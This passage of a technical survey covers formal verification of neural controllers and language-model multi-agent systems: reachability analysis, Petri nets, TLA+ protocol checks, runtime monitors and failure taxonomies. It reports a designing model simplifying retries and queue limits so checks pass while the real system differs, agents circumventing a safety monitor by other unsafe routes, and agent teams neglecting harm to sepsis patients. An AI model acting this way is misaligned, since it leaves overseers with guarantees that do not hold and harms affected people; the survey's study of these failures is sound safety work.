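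To find a counterexample to a requirement that something must *eventually* happen, the program looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal, since the system could repeat that loop forever. As printed, though, the algorithm compares the sets of states that the system can reach after different numbers of steps, and these sets can overlap even if no run repeats a state. Suppose a system counts down to 0 and may start at 2 or 3. After one step it is at 1 or 2. Both sets contain 2, so the algorithm would report a loop, although every run reaches 0. A correct search must check that the same run visits the state twice.

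Even a correct search may find nothing in a continuous space, because a system that halves its distance to the goal at every step never reaches it and never returns to an earlier state. Hosseini and colleagues used the search, up to 20 steps deep, to check whether a controller always swings a pendulum upright. Boxes alone settled none of the 12 cases, and three of the four cases with the largest network ran out of time.

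### Several agents at once

The same program can check several agents with memory in one system by adding each agent's inequalities to the list. In the test, two or four agents moved around a plane with as many landmarks as agents, each controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of eight units. The program checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, using time windows of at most nine steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. Neither requirement covers collisions, although avoiding them is part of the agents' task.

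Gates and colleagues avoid the joint problem altogether. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the fact that an agent often reacts only to its neighbors. In a platoon of vehicles, each one adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front. The computer can therefore calculate a vehicle's next box from its own current box and that of the vehicle ahead, then do the same for the next vehicle. The table shows how long this took compared with treating the whole platoon as one system:

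| Vehicles | One vehicle at a time | Whole platoon at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 s | 4 s |
| 3 | 12 s | 563 s |
| 5 | 21 s | 41,025 s |

Gates and colleagues report that both approaches gave the same bounds. They then analyzed a platoon of nine vehicles and a power network with four areas, each with a controller meant to keep the frequency stable. The gap between two vehicles is part of the rear vehicle's state, so that vehicle's box can be enough to prove that it doesn't hit the one ahead. A requirement that involves distant agents would be harder to prove, because separate boxes contain no information about how those agents' states are related. The method also assumes linear physics and agents that all act at the same moments.

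Rui Yan, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced neuro-symbolic games in 2022 for agents that share a continuous space but perceive it through neural networks. Each network assigns the situation to one of finitely many categories, such as "obstacle ahead", and the agent decides based on the category and a finite internal state. The networks thus divide the space into finitely many regions, and an algorithm can calculate with one value per region instead of one per point. It may have to split the regions further as it looks more steps ahead. The examples include two cars competing for parking spaces and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These algorithms construct good strategies for the agents but don't check decisions that a trained network has already learned to make, so they suit systems that use neural networks only for perception.

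### How far the methods reach

The experiments differ in what they prove, for how long and for how many agents:

| Experiment | Property | Networks | Horizon | Agents with networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Bound on collision risk | 5 layers of 25 units | Up to 40 s | 1 |
| Clavière and colleagues | No collision | 45 networks, 3 MB in total | 20 s | 1 |
| ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues | Plane stays on runway | 7 layers | Unlimited | 1 |
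| Hosseini and colleagues, cart | Pole stays up | Up to 32 recurrent units | Unlimited | 1 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, lander | Limited tilt | 2 recurrent layers of 32 units | 10 steps | 1 |
| Hosseini and colleagues, landmarks | First agent reaches landmark | 2 recurrent layers of 8 units each | Windows of up to 9 steps | 2 or 4 |
| Gates and colleagues, vehicles | Bounds on gap and speed | 2 layers of 15 units each | 0.5 s | 9 |
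| Gates and colleagues, power | Bounds on frequency | 2 layers of 10 units per connection | 3 s | 4 |

No experiment combines an unlimited horizon with several neural agents.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends the reports of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, as a survey of methods for neural networks that control physical systems. In the 2026 round for such systems, four tools worked on 12 problems, down from five tools in 2025. The controllers in these problems are typically feedforward networks. A separate competition, VNN-COMP, tests single networks outside a control loop. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one participating tool, NNV, can also propagate sets of states through recurrent networks and control loops, which the competition does not require. It does this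 either exactly or with over-approximation. In the competition, NNV first looks for a counterexample and computes sets only if it finds none.

Language models are much larger than any of these networks. The lander's policy has 64 recurrent units, so ten steps involve 640. Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, has 32 layers with 11,008 feedforward units each, or about 352,000 units per token. A reply of 100 tokens would involve about 35 million. Language models also use smooth functions such as softmax, which linear inequalities can only approximate.

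The more basic obstacle is that text has no useful equivalent of a box. Two drone positions a centimeter apart usually lead to the same action and to similar next positions, so it makes sense to treat them together. A computer could also draw a box around the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the tokens "approve" and "reject", but almost all points in that box correspond to no text. Changing a single word in a prompt can also change everything that follows.

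One verified system can contain both kinds of agent. Suppose a language model chooses where a drone should fly next, and a small network steers it there. The analyst can assume that the language model may choose any permitted destination, and calculate the steering network's behavior for all of them at once. If no calculated region contains a collision, the guarantee against collisions holds whatever the language model chooses, as long as the surrounding program rejects destinations outside the permitted area.

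### What a colored net would need

A colored net can already contain the drone and its network, but the analysis has to change. Each marking in the store would describe a region instead of exact values, much like the pairs of a box and a command that Clavière and colleagues use. The exploration would need four new operations:

1. When a guard depends on a continuous value, cut the region into a part where the guard is true and a part where it is false.
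2. When an arc expression runs a network, calculate a region that contains every possible output.
3. When time passes between firings, calculate how the continuous values change in the meantime.
4. When a new marking appears, check whether a stored region already contains it, instead of looking for an identical marking.

The repaired lock example, with the guard N(draft) > 0 on taking r2, shows the first operation. Let the draft be a number x between 0 and 1, and let N(x) = ReLU(x − 0.3) − 0.1. After A takes r1, the region for its draft is the whole range from 0 to 1. The guard splits this range at 0.4. A can take r2 if x is above 0.4; otherwise, both agents wait forever. With B's markings included, the exploration finds seven markings and two deadlocks, the same result as reducing each draft to "pass" or "fail". Here the computer derives the two groups from the network, so the analyst doesn't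 have to know them in advance.

If the tool can only calculate that the score lies between −0.1 and 0.6, it can't make this cut. It must then assume both that A may continue and that A may be stuck, because an over-approximation that only adds possible firings can hide the deadlock. The exploration may also never end, because it can keep finding new regions that no stored region contains. Rounding every region outward to a fixed grid within a bounded space guarantees that the exploration ends, but causes more false alarms.

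Continuous and hybrid Petri nets cover only part of this. In a continuous Petri net, places hold real amounts instead of whole tokens, and a transition can fire by a fraction. This suits liquids or large numbers of identical parts, but in the lock example it would let an agent take half a lock. A hybrid Petri net keeps ordinary tokens for locks and messages and adds continuous places for quantities such as the water in a tank, which change at certain rates while the tokens allow it. This provides a notation for the third operation, but standard hybrid nets describe the rates with constants or simple formulas. An analyst who adds a neural network still needs one of the methods above to calculate its possible outputs.

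## Trials of language-model agents running checked protocols

For agents that write text, the practical option is to check the protocol around them, allowing each reply to be any of those listed in the Petri net model. The check covers all the listed replies, but it assumes that the agents follow the protocol. Language models receive the protocol as written instructions, which they may not follow, and only trials can show how often they deviate.

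*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed trials of this kind. A language model designed coordination protocols for 48 tasks, and a checker explored each protocol exhaustively. Other language models then worked on the tasks in 3,456 simulated runs.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

Each task describes, in ordinary language, three to seven agents that share resources such as laboratory instruments or build servers. The designing model, Claude Opus 4.6, first wrote a topology, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them, with the message labels each channel accepts. (A counter stands for a limited supply, such as eight biological samples.) A program then rejected topologies with simple faults, such as a channel to an agent that isn't on the list.

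Next, the model wrote one process for each agent in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode. A process is a sequence of steps in which the agent sends or receives a message, or takes or releases a lock. Where the agent must make a decision, such as whether to approve a draft, the process has an either/or statement with one branch for each possible decision. A standard tool translates the processes into TLA+, a specification language, and a program called TLC checks the result.

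TLC explores every reachable state of a model, in the same way as a state-space tool for colored nets. The two kinds of model correspond closely:

| In the TLA+ model | In a colored net |
|---|---|
| An agent's position in its process | The place that holds the agent's token |
| The owner of a lock | The place or color of the lock's token |
| The messages waiting in a channel | A token whose color is a list of messages |
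| One step of a process | One firing |
| Either/or | A free variable, or several transitions that compete for one token |
| A state in which no process can move, although some haven't finished | A deadlock |

An analyst could therefore rewrite these protocols as colored nets and get the same answers, although the number of states might differ.

TLC checked four main requirements, all of them safety properties: the agents never deadlock, two agents never hold the same lock, no agent finishes while it still holds a lock, and no messages remain once all agents have finished.

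Xia and colleagues also required that no channel hold more than three waiting messages, so TLC reports a violation if any run adds a fourth. In the packet protocol, the Limit place instead stops the sender when the network is full, which removes some runs from the model. A protocol that passes the TLC check never needs a longer queue, so the limit excludes none of its runs. They repeated the check with limits of 3, 5 and 7 on five of the hardest tasks. Four passed at every limit, which was guaranteed because a model that never exceeds three messages has the same states under a higher limit. The fifth ran out of time at all three limits.

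When TLC found a violation, the language model received the counterexample and edited the processes, and TLC checked the new version.

### Errors the checker found

Thirty of the 48 protocols (62.5%) were correct at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Fourteen of the 16 easy tasks passed at the first attempt, but only four of the 16 hard ones did. The final protocols ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and TLC checked each in under 60 seconds, usually in less than one second.

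These times are short because the tasks are small. The benchmark includes the dining philosophers problem, which has 336 states for three philosophers, about 17,000 for five and 867,000 for seven. Each added philosopher multiplies the number of states by about seven, so at that rate 15 philosophers would have roughly six trillion. The ring of agents in the earlier example has only 478 markings for seven agents, probably because it divides each agent's cycle into fewer steps.

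Twenty of the 29 repairs dealt with deadlocks. Five followed checks that ran out of time, three corrected syntax errors, and one dealt with leftover messages. All nine tasks that involve only locks passed at the first attempt. The standard way to prevent deadlocks in these tasks is to take locks in a fixed order, which language models do well. Messages caused more problems, mostly of two kinds.

In seven cases, an agent decided which message to wait for before it knew which one would arrive. In a colored net, this mistake would be a transition that moves the agent to a place called "waiting for A", whether or not A has written. If only B writes, the agent waits forever. The correct net has two transitions, one enabled by a message from A and the other by a message from B.

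In six other cases, a central agent stopped too early. In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. In the first version of the protocol, the analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. TLC found a run of 97 steps in which the reviewer then asks the fourth researcher for a revision, and the researcher requests new figures from the analyst, which has already stopped. The researcher waits for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst records which researchers are done and stops only when all of them are. A test would reveal the original error only if a late revision happened to require new figures.

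### Language models carry out the protocols

The agents in the trials ran on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano, two small models, so the failure rates don't indicate how current leading models would perform. The agents' tools were simulated, and Xia and colleagues injected zero, one or two faults, such as a build that fails. They compared four arrangements:

- **Monitor:** Each agent's prompt contains its checked process word for word. A program rejects any operation on a lock, channel or message label that the topology doesn't list, and an agent that asks for a lock in use has to wait.
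- **Prompts only:** The agents have prompts based on the same protocol and the same tools, but no program compares their operations with the topology.
- **Mediator:** A program manages all locks and messages on the agents' behalf.
- **Chat only:** The agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks, channels or a protocol.

The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

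| Arrangement | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met | Average share of objectives met | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 93 s |
| Prompts only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 136 s |
| Mediator | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 125 s |
| Chat only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 229 s |

The first two rows show the effect of the monitor, because both groups of agents worked from the checked protocol. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. The share of runs that got stuck was less than half as high with the monitor as without it.

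The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but more than half of its runs left some objective unmet. It could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, whereas agents under the monitor could try something else. A low deadlock rate therefore doesn't show that agents met their objectives, just as the frozen-lake agent had a perfect safety score but never left the top row. The chat-only result provides little evidence about the effect of checking, because those agents lacked locks, channels and a protocol all at once.

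Replacing GPT-5 mini with the weaker GPT-5 nano lowered the average share of objectives met by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with prompts or chat only. Xia and colleagues conclude that the verified protocol prevents about half of the loss from using a weaker model. But the prompts-only agents also worked from the verified protocol, so enforcing the protocol better explains the smaller loss with the monitor or the mediator.

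To isolate the effect of checking, Xia and colleagues took 15 tasks and ran both a protocol that had failed the check and its repaired version, always with the monitor. Deadlock or livelock ended 42 of the 135 runs with unrepaired protocols (31.1%) and 19 of the 135 with repaired ones (14.1%). The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest when no tool failed, which makes sense because faults send agents into the retries and detours that designers tend to overlook.

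One of these tasks shows why testing alone is a poor substitute for state-space analysis. In the protocol that failed the check, a developer can hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a test runner can hold the build server while waiting for the repository, as in the lock example. But none of the nine runs with this protocol ended in deadlock or livelock, and without faults it met every objective. With two injected faults, the share of objectives met fell to 70.8%, while the repaired protocol stayed at 100%. The failed protocol also let the reviewer finish too early, which may explain more of that loss than the locks do.

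Designing and checking a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average, and each run with the monitor cost about $0.19. A single agent that did all the work in sequence cost $0.10 per run, with no risk of deadlock between agents, but took about three times as long. The protocol is therefore worthwhile mainly when speed matters or when the work requires several agents.

### Why checked protocols still got stuck

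The monitor checks whether an operation is on the list, but not whether it is the agent's turn to perform it. In the repaired lock example, if B ignores its instructions and takes r2 first, the monitor accepts the operation because B is allowed to use r2. The original deadlock is then possible again.

Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to such departures from the checked order. The departures probably explain most of it, but the published figures can't confirm this because they combine deadlock with livelock, which TLC never tested for. For example, if a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft and a writer keeps resubmitting it, both follow the protocol exactly and all four requirements hold.

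They deliberately left such loops out of the check, since a reviewer may have good reasons to reject a draft many times, and requiring every run to end would rule out correct protocols. An analyst can instead require that the intended end stay reachable from every state. This allows any number of rejections but exposes loops that have no way out, such as those it revealed in the revised packet protocol.

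Xia and colleagues suggest closing the enforcement gap by having the monitor track each agent's position in its process. The monitor could then stop B from taking r2 first, but it still couldn't make a silent agent act. A stricter monitor might also have the mediator's weakness when tools fail in ways the protocol doesn't cover.

A third problem arises before any agent runs. Five of the 29 repairs followed checks that ran out of time, all on hard tasks. To get the checks to finish, the designing model lowered the queue limit or simplified how agents retry failed work, while the simulation kept the original retries. The real system can then do things that the checked model can't, which is the opposite of an over-approximation, so passing the check no longer rules out a deadlock in the real system.

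Simplifying retries is particularly risky because late retries caused the deadlocks in which a central agent had finished too early. In the paired test, one task whose repair was prompted by a timeout showed no benefit from the repaired protocol, and another showed only a moderate benefit. The task that timed out at all three queue limits is also among the 48 verified tasks, with 775,000 states, so it probably passed only after a repair of this kind.

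### Deadlock freedom without exploration

Bollig and colleagues avoid state-space analysis and its time limits by generating the agents' programs from a single description of the whole workflow. The developer writes this description in a notation based on message sequence charts, which are diagrams with a vertical line for each agent and arrows for the messages between them. A translation called projection then extracts each agent's part.

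The first example has four agents. A planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, a reviewer sends a critique to an orchestrator. In either case, an executor carries out the plan and sends the result to the orchestrator, which combines what it has received into a summary.

The orchestrator has no way to determine whether a critique is coming. If it processes whatever arrives first and the executor is faster than the reviewer, it takes the result before the critique, and the specified workflow can't then be completed. Projection solves this by adding a message from the planner to the orchestrator that identifies the chosen branch. If that branch includes a critique, the orchestrator waits for it before taking the result.

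The same applies to loops. If agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to continue, and agent B has to do one step per round, B can't know when to stop unless A signals B in every round. With such signals, the analyst in the survey-paper task would have known that another round was coming.

The proof of deadlock freedom follows the structure of the workflow, showing that sends and receives match first in a single message, then in sequences, branches and loops built from smaller parts. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so the channels can be unlimited. The projected program also controls the order of steps and calls the language model only for individual actions, so the model can't take steps out of order as it can under the monitor.

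However, the language has no locks, and the proof assumes that every call made inside an action returns. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that waits for a lock inside an action, since that call may never return. It also doesn't cover what the agents write.

### Checking plans and recorded runs

If a task needs only a finite plan, an analyst can check the plan itself. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that assemble printed parts. GPT-5 divides the work among the robots and specifies which tasks must come before others. A program then turns this plan into an automaton that represents every order in which the tasks can start and finish.

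Each safety rule becomes a small automaton with a violation state. One rule might require that a robot moves a pin before another moves a gear, and another that two robots never use the assembly station at once. The program then searches all reachable combinations of a plan state and a rule state. If it reaches a violation, GPT-5 receives the sequence of events that led there and revises the plan, up to five times. The table shows the averages over 20 trials per scenario:

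| Robots, parts, rules | States explored | Checking time | Rules satisfied without checks | Rules satisfied with checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 2 | 170 | 0.10 s | 50% | 92.5% |
| 3, 4, 3 | 1,378 | 1.53 s | 75.93% | 91.67% |
| 4, 6, 4 | 14,618 | 25.46 s | 50% | 86.25% |

The last column measures how well GPT-5 repaired its plans, not how reliable the check is. In the largest scenario, the score of 86.25% means that the final plans broke a rule in 11 of 80 cases, so at least three of the 20 plans were still unsafe. The search detected these violations before any robot moved, and a controller can refuse such plans. The results assume that an expert has confirmed the formal version of every rule.

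The checking times seem longer than necessary. This program handled fewer than 600 states per second in the largest scenario, while TLC, running 12 parallel processes, handled about 170,000 per second on the survey-paper protocol.

*AgentVerify* (2026) also treats the language model as a free choice, here inside a state machine with about 120 states. The states represent events such as "the agent writes to a database", and 23 templates express rules about their order, for example that an agent must never delete something and then send an email. Although the title describes this as model checking, the experiments checked recorded runs. A recorded run is a single path through the state space, so finding no violation in it doesn't rule out violations in other runs.

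The experiments tested an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo in 15 scenarios. Checking the complete record after each run was accurate in 13 scenarios (86.67%), and testing simple conditions before and after each action was accurate in 12 (80%), a difference that isn't statistically significant. The framework's monitor, which works during the run, reached only 6.67% accuracy because the violations often stretched over more steps than its time window covered. It missed every violation classed as catastrophic. The check after the run found them all, but too late to prevent any damage. Dantas and colleagues rate this study as having a high risk of bias.

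Some of the templates also need information that no state machine contains. For example, one requires that replies to people are never deceptive. The checker can apply this rule only if something else has already labeled each reply as deceptive or honest, and the labeling is the difficult part.

*Agentproof* comes closer to exhaustive checking because it examines the whole graph of possible steps. It covers four common agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK) and reports an example path for each defect. Dead ends, unreachable exits and missing human approvals were common among the 18 workflows chosen for the test.

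### What monitors can guarantee

The monitor in the trials by Xia and colleagues compares each operation with a fixed list. *AgentGuard* (2025) proposes a monitor that builds its model as the agent runs. The monitor translates what the agent reads and writes into events, estimates the probability of each next event, and keeps recalculating the risk of failure. It needs no protocol in advance, but its model contains only behavior that the agent has already shown or that the designers have added, so it can warn of a likely failure but can't rule out a new one.

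Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. Monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65% in one study of household agents. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The mediator had a similar gap between preventing errors and completing tasks, but for a different reason.

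Enforcement works better when the rule concerns shared data, which a program can control completely. Khan used TLC on models with two agents and at most four operations to show that four kinds of data conflict can occur. Small models are enough for this because one counterexample proves that a conflict is possible. To show that certain programs prevent the conflicts, Khan used machine-checked proofs instead of state-space exploration.

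One of the conflicts arises when a supervisor withdraws a plan that another agent has already acted on. Khan tested the remedy, a program that tracks such dependencies and cancels the affected work, on agents from three model families. The supervisors withdrew their plans in 0%, 15.5% and 44.5% of the sessions. In all 120 sessions with a withdrawn plan, the program prevented the conflict that occurred without it. This result comes from only two families, because supervisors from the third never withdrew a plan.

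Khan also measured how many extra text tokens it takes to prevent decisions based on outdated data, such as the booking for June 14. Locking the data from when an agent reads it until the agent writes multiplied the number of text tokens by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another. Letting agents work without locks, and making them start again if the data had changed, added only about 8% on one workload.

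### Petri nets that run agents

Several recent systems use a Petri net to run language-model agents. This could remove the mismatch between the order of steps that was checked and the order the agents follow. The engine fires only enabled transitions, so an agent can't take a step that the net doesn't permit, and an analyst could explore the state space of the same net that runs the agents. But the published evaluations of these systems don't include a state-space check.

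TB-CSPN comes closest to the models in the earlier sections because it uses a colored net for coordination. Its language models only label incoming text by topic, and a transition can fire when a topic's weight passes a threshold. To check the net, each threshold test could be replaced with a free choice between "passed" and "not passed", which would keep the exact weights out of the state space. The published tests measured performance instead. TB-CSPN was 62.5% faster than a comparable LangGraph-style program and made 66.7% fewer language-model calls.

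In tests with 10 to 100 agents, TB-CSPN's memory use also grew more slowly than the number of agents. Its developers present this as evidence against the usual concerns about scaling Petri nets, but this confuses running a net with checking it. A running net needs to store only its current marking, while state explosion concerns the number of reachable markings.

Leu's Agentic-Nets sort transitions into six types by the kind of work they do, including passing tokens on, calling a web service, asking a language model a single question, and letting an agent work in a loop of limited length. This divides every workflow into a predictable part and a part with free choices, whichever language model it uses. The division is good preparation for a state-space check, but the evaluation consists of a case study and a preliminary analysis. Agentic-Nets' *The Harness Control System* (2026), a white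 paper for software of the same name, presents a Petri net as the engine for agents, their memories and their workflows.

In *LAMAS*, published in August 2026, Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues describe a newer design that separates positions in an organization, which carry rights and duties, from the agents that fill them. A Petri net describes the engine that assigns agents to positions, forms teams and carries out their plans. The design includes a simulator that predicts the effect of a reorganization by replacing the agents with random models. Simulation follows one run at a time, so it can't show that a deadlock is impossible.

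LAMAS would also be harder to check than the other designs because the organization can change its own rules while it runs. A state space computed for the current rules does not cover later rules unless the model includes every change the system could make to itself. Dellen and colleagues acknowledge that a system that analyzes itself raises problems of performance and decidability, and therefore use a simplified model for planning.

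*Petri Net-Powered Agents*, from the software company HASH, makes the most direct promise of verification. It describes workflows that "can be formally verified", with guarantees such as human approval before deployment. A state-space check is well suited to this kind of rule. So far, though, the exhaustive explorations of agent protocols and plans have used TLA+ and ordinary automata, while the Petri nets have been used to run the agents.

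## Recorded failures of multi-agent systems, and which of them a marking can express

Most multi-agent systems run without any formal check, and their logs contain more kinds of failure than deadlocks and steps taken out of order. Some of these failures can be expressed as conditions on a marking, so state-space analysis could have found them before the system ran. Others depend on what a text means, which a net can't determine.

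### The MAST taxonomy

Many studies of such failures start from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, based it on seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. Experts read 150 execution logs, called traces, and derived 14 failure modes in three categories from them. OpenAI's o1 model then labeled 1,642 traces with these modes.

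About 44% of the failures were system design issues, such as agents repeating finished steps or failing to stop when they should. Another 32% were misalignment between agents, such as one drifting off the task or acting against its own stated reasoning. The remaining 24% were verification problems, where agents stopped too early or checked their results badly.

Cohen's kappa measures how far labelers agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.88 among the experts, 0.77 between o1 and the experts, and 0.79 on systems and tasks outside the original set. These values are good, but the exact shares of the three categories are less stable than they look. An earlier version of the study, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes, used just over 200 traces and reported shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%.

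The traces come from models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and nobody appears to have repeated the full count on current models. Later papers mostly reuse the categories. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), for example, applies them to systems built on the newer open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each mode's share of failures also depends on how a system is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, the most common mode in MAST, requires a shared process and doesn't occur when each agent keeps its own context. Those systems have other problems, such as agents never discovering what another agent can do.

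### What a net would need to express each failure

The classification in this table is this report's author's own. Cemri and colleagues didn't ask which failures a formal model could express, and another analyst might classify several of the modes differently.

| What a net would need | Failure modes and their shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Places for messages, tasks and agents' positions | Not knowing when to stop (12.4%), stopping too early (6.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%) | 20.5% |
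| A record of the past in the tokens | Repeating steps (15.7%), losing conversation history (2.8%), restarting a conversation (2.2%), withholding information (0.9%) | 21.6% |
| A judgment of meaning | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), disobeying the task (11.8%), incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), disobeying one's role (1.5%) | 58.0% |

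A query can detect that an agent has stopped too early by searching for markings in which its token is in the place "finished" while a message to it is still waiting. To detect a repeated step, the net must also record how often the step has occurred, but it only needs to distinguish never, once, and more than once. No color set lets the net determine whether a summary is wrong or an agent has misread its instructions. The net can carry a label such as "correct", but something outside the net has to assign it.

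By this count, a net could express about 42% of the recorded failures. The figure would rise to 52% if it included missing checks and disobeyed roles, since a net can show whether a check took place and which agent acted. But it could also be much lower, because stopping too early is hard to model. An agent often stops too early because it wrongly believes the work is complete. If the net makes it wait for a "complete" token, someone must still judge whether the work is complete. If the net lets it stop at any time, the net would contain the failure for every agent, including one that never stops early.

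MAST has no category for deadlocks or conflicts over shared resources, the failures that nets express best. Agents in the MAST frameworks mostly hold conversations, so they have few opportunities to compete for a lock or overwrite each other's data. Such failures can be common in other settings. In the trials by Xia and colleagues, deadlock or livelock ended between 4.5% and 32.6% of the GPT-5 mini runs, depending on the arrangement.

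### Stale data and other concurrency anomalies

Khan defines five anomalies that can arise when agents share data and each takes seconds or minutes to write its next output. The last column adds what a colored net would need to express them.

| Anomaly | What happens | What the tokens must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first then writes a result based on the old value | A version number for each shared value |
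| Phantom tool | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before it acts | The list of available tools |
| Causal cascade | A result stands although the system has withdrawn an earlier result it relied on | The earlier results that each result depends on |
| Tool-effect reordering | Several actions take effect in a different order from the intended one | The intended and the actual order |
| Split view | Two agents read different values from two copies of the same data | The contents of each copy |

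Stale generation occurs exactly when one agent reads a value at time r, another writes a different value at time w, and the first commits its result at time c, where r < w < c. The June 14 booking in Khan's travel example meets this condition.

Version numbers that keep rising would make the state space infinite, but one bit per agent can replace them by recording whether anyone has written the value since that agent read it. With two agents and one shared value, each agent is idle, working from current data, or working from outdated data. Eight of the nine combinations are reachable, with 16 arcs between them. The ninth, in which both work from outdated data, can't occur, because an agent's data becomes outdated only when the other agent finishes a write and becomes idle. The shortest run with a stale write has four firings: A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes. Khan's counterexample from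 TLC has the same length.

Khan handled split view separately from the other four anomalies. The 274-step machine-checked proofs use Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. They show that the detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering match their definitions exactly, while the one for cascades may raise false alarms on ordinary logs. They also cover four successive designs, each preventing one more anomaly than the one before. State-space exploration alone would have covered far less. The largest exploration completed, with two agents, one shared value and at most three operations, produced 9.3 million states. With three agents and six operations, the model checker TLC passed 150 million states without finishing in ten minutes.

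How often stale generation occurs depends almost entirely on how the agents share data. In three workflows run with GPT-4o, it occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, but Khan had designed them to span that range. Of six further workflows based on public example templates, the five without shared data had no cases in 500 sessions, while the one with a shared workspace had cases in 90 of 100.

Khan also ran the detector on the public MAST traces. Only 600 of the 1,242 traces could be converted into a suitable format, and none of these contained a stale generation. Few of them had the necessary structure, in which one agent reads shared data that another then changes. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems with a shared workspace, and it doesn't cover the unconverted traces.

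A stale read doesn't always change an agent's decision. In one workflow, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, and the detector reported 143 stale reads. Khan repeated the agents' decisions using the current value instead of the old one. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 of its cases, and the editor's in none of its 100. A net with version numbers would report all 143, because whether an agent relies on what it has read depends on the content's meaning, which version numbers don't capture.

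### Harm without a broken protocol

Agents can also follow every communication rule and still do badly as a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of agents may behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same kind of model.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to detect at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both on the task's data. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model.

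With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's behavior is therefore hard to predict from how the model behaves when working alone or how the team behaves on another task.

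In a net of this project, the run would look successful: every programmer delivers a module, the manager closes every task, and the net reaches its intended end. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the harm to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents leave a problem alone because it lies outside their own assignment. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 percentage points. It shrank as the statistical analysis took these behaviors into account:

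| Behaviors taken into account | Remaining advantage of the single agent |
|---|---|
| None | 24 points |
| Testing | 18 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 17 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 4 points |

A net can require a test before the project ends, and a query can find every run that skips it. But testing explains only about a quarter of the gap in this analysis. Most of the gap is associated with whether an agent tried to fix the harm, and recognizing harm or a genuine repair requires judgment. These are correlations, since nobody assigned the behaviors at random, and in the news task the behaviors explained only 16% of the gap. All the models came from one company.

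The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. A net can represent the safety lead's permissions, but not how well the lead uses them.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents that each serve one user and share a limited resource with a single coordinator that serves everyone. With Claude Opus 5, teams that shared a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the coordinator achieved 64%. In a fully booked clinic, the teams handled 70.5% of urgent patients correctly, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

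One of these failures can be expressed as a standard condition on a marking. Groups of users ordered food or booked a trip together, and one user made a special request, such as paying more than an equal share. In 94% to 99% of the completed runs, the request had been sent to the agent that completed the order. But it was in that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of the completed runs, because the agent completed the order before reading its messages. In a net, this is a marking in which the transition "check out" can fire while a message to the same agent is still waiting.

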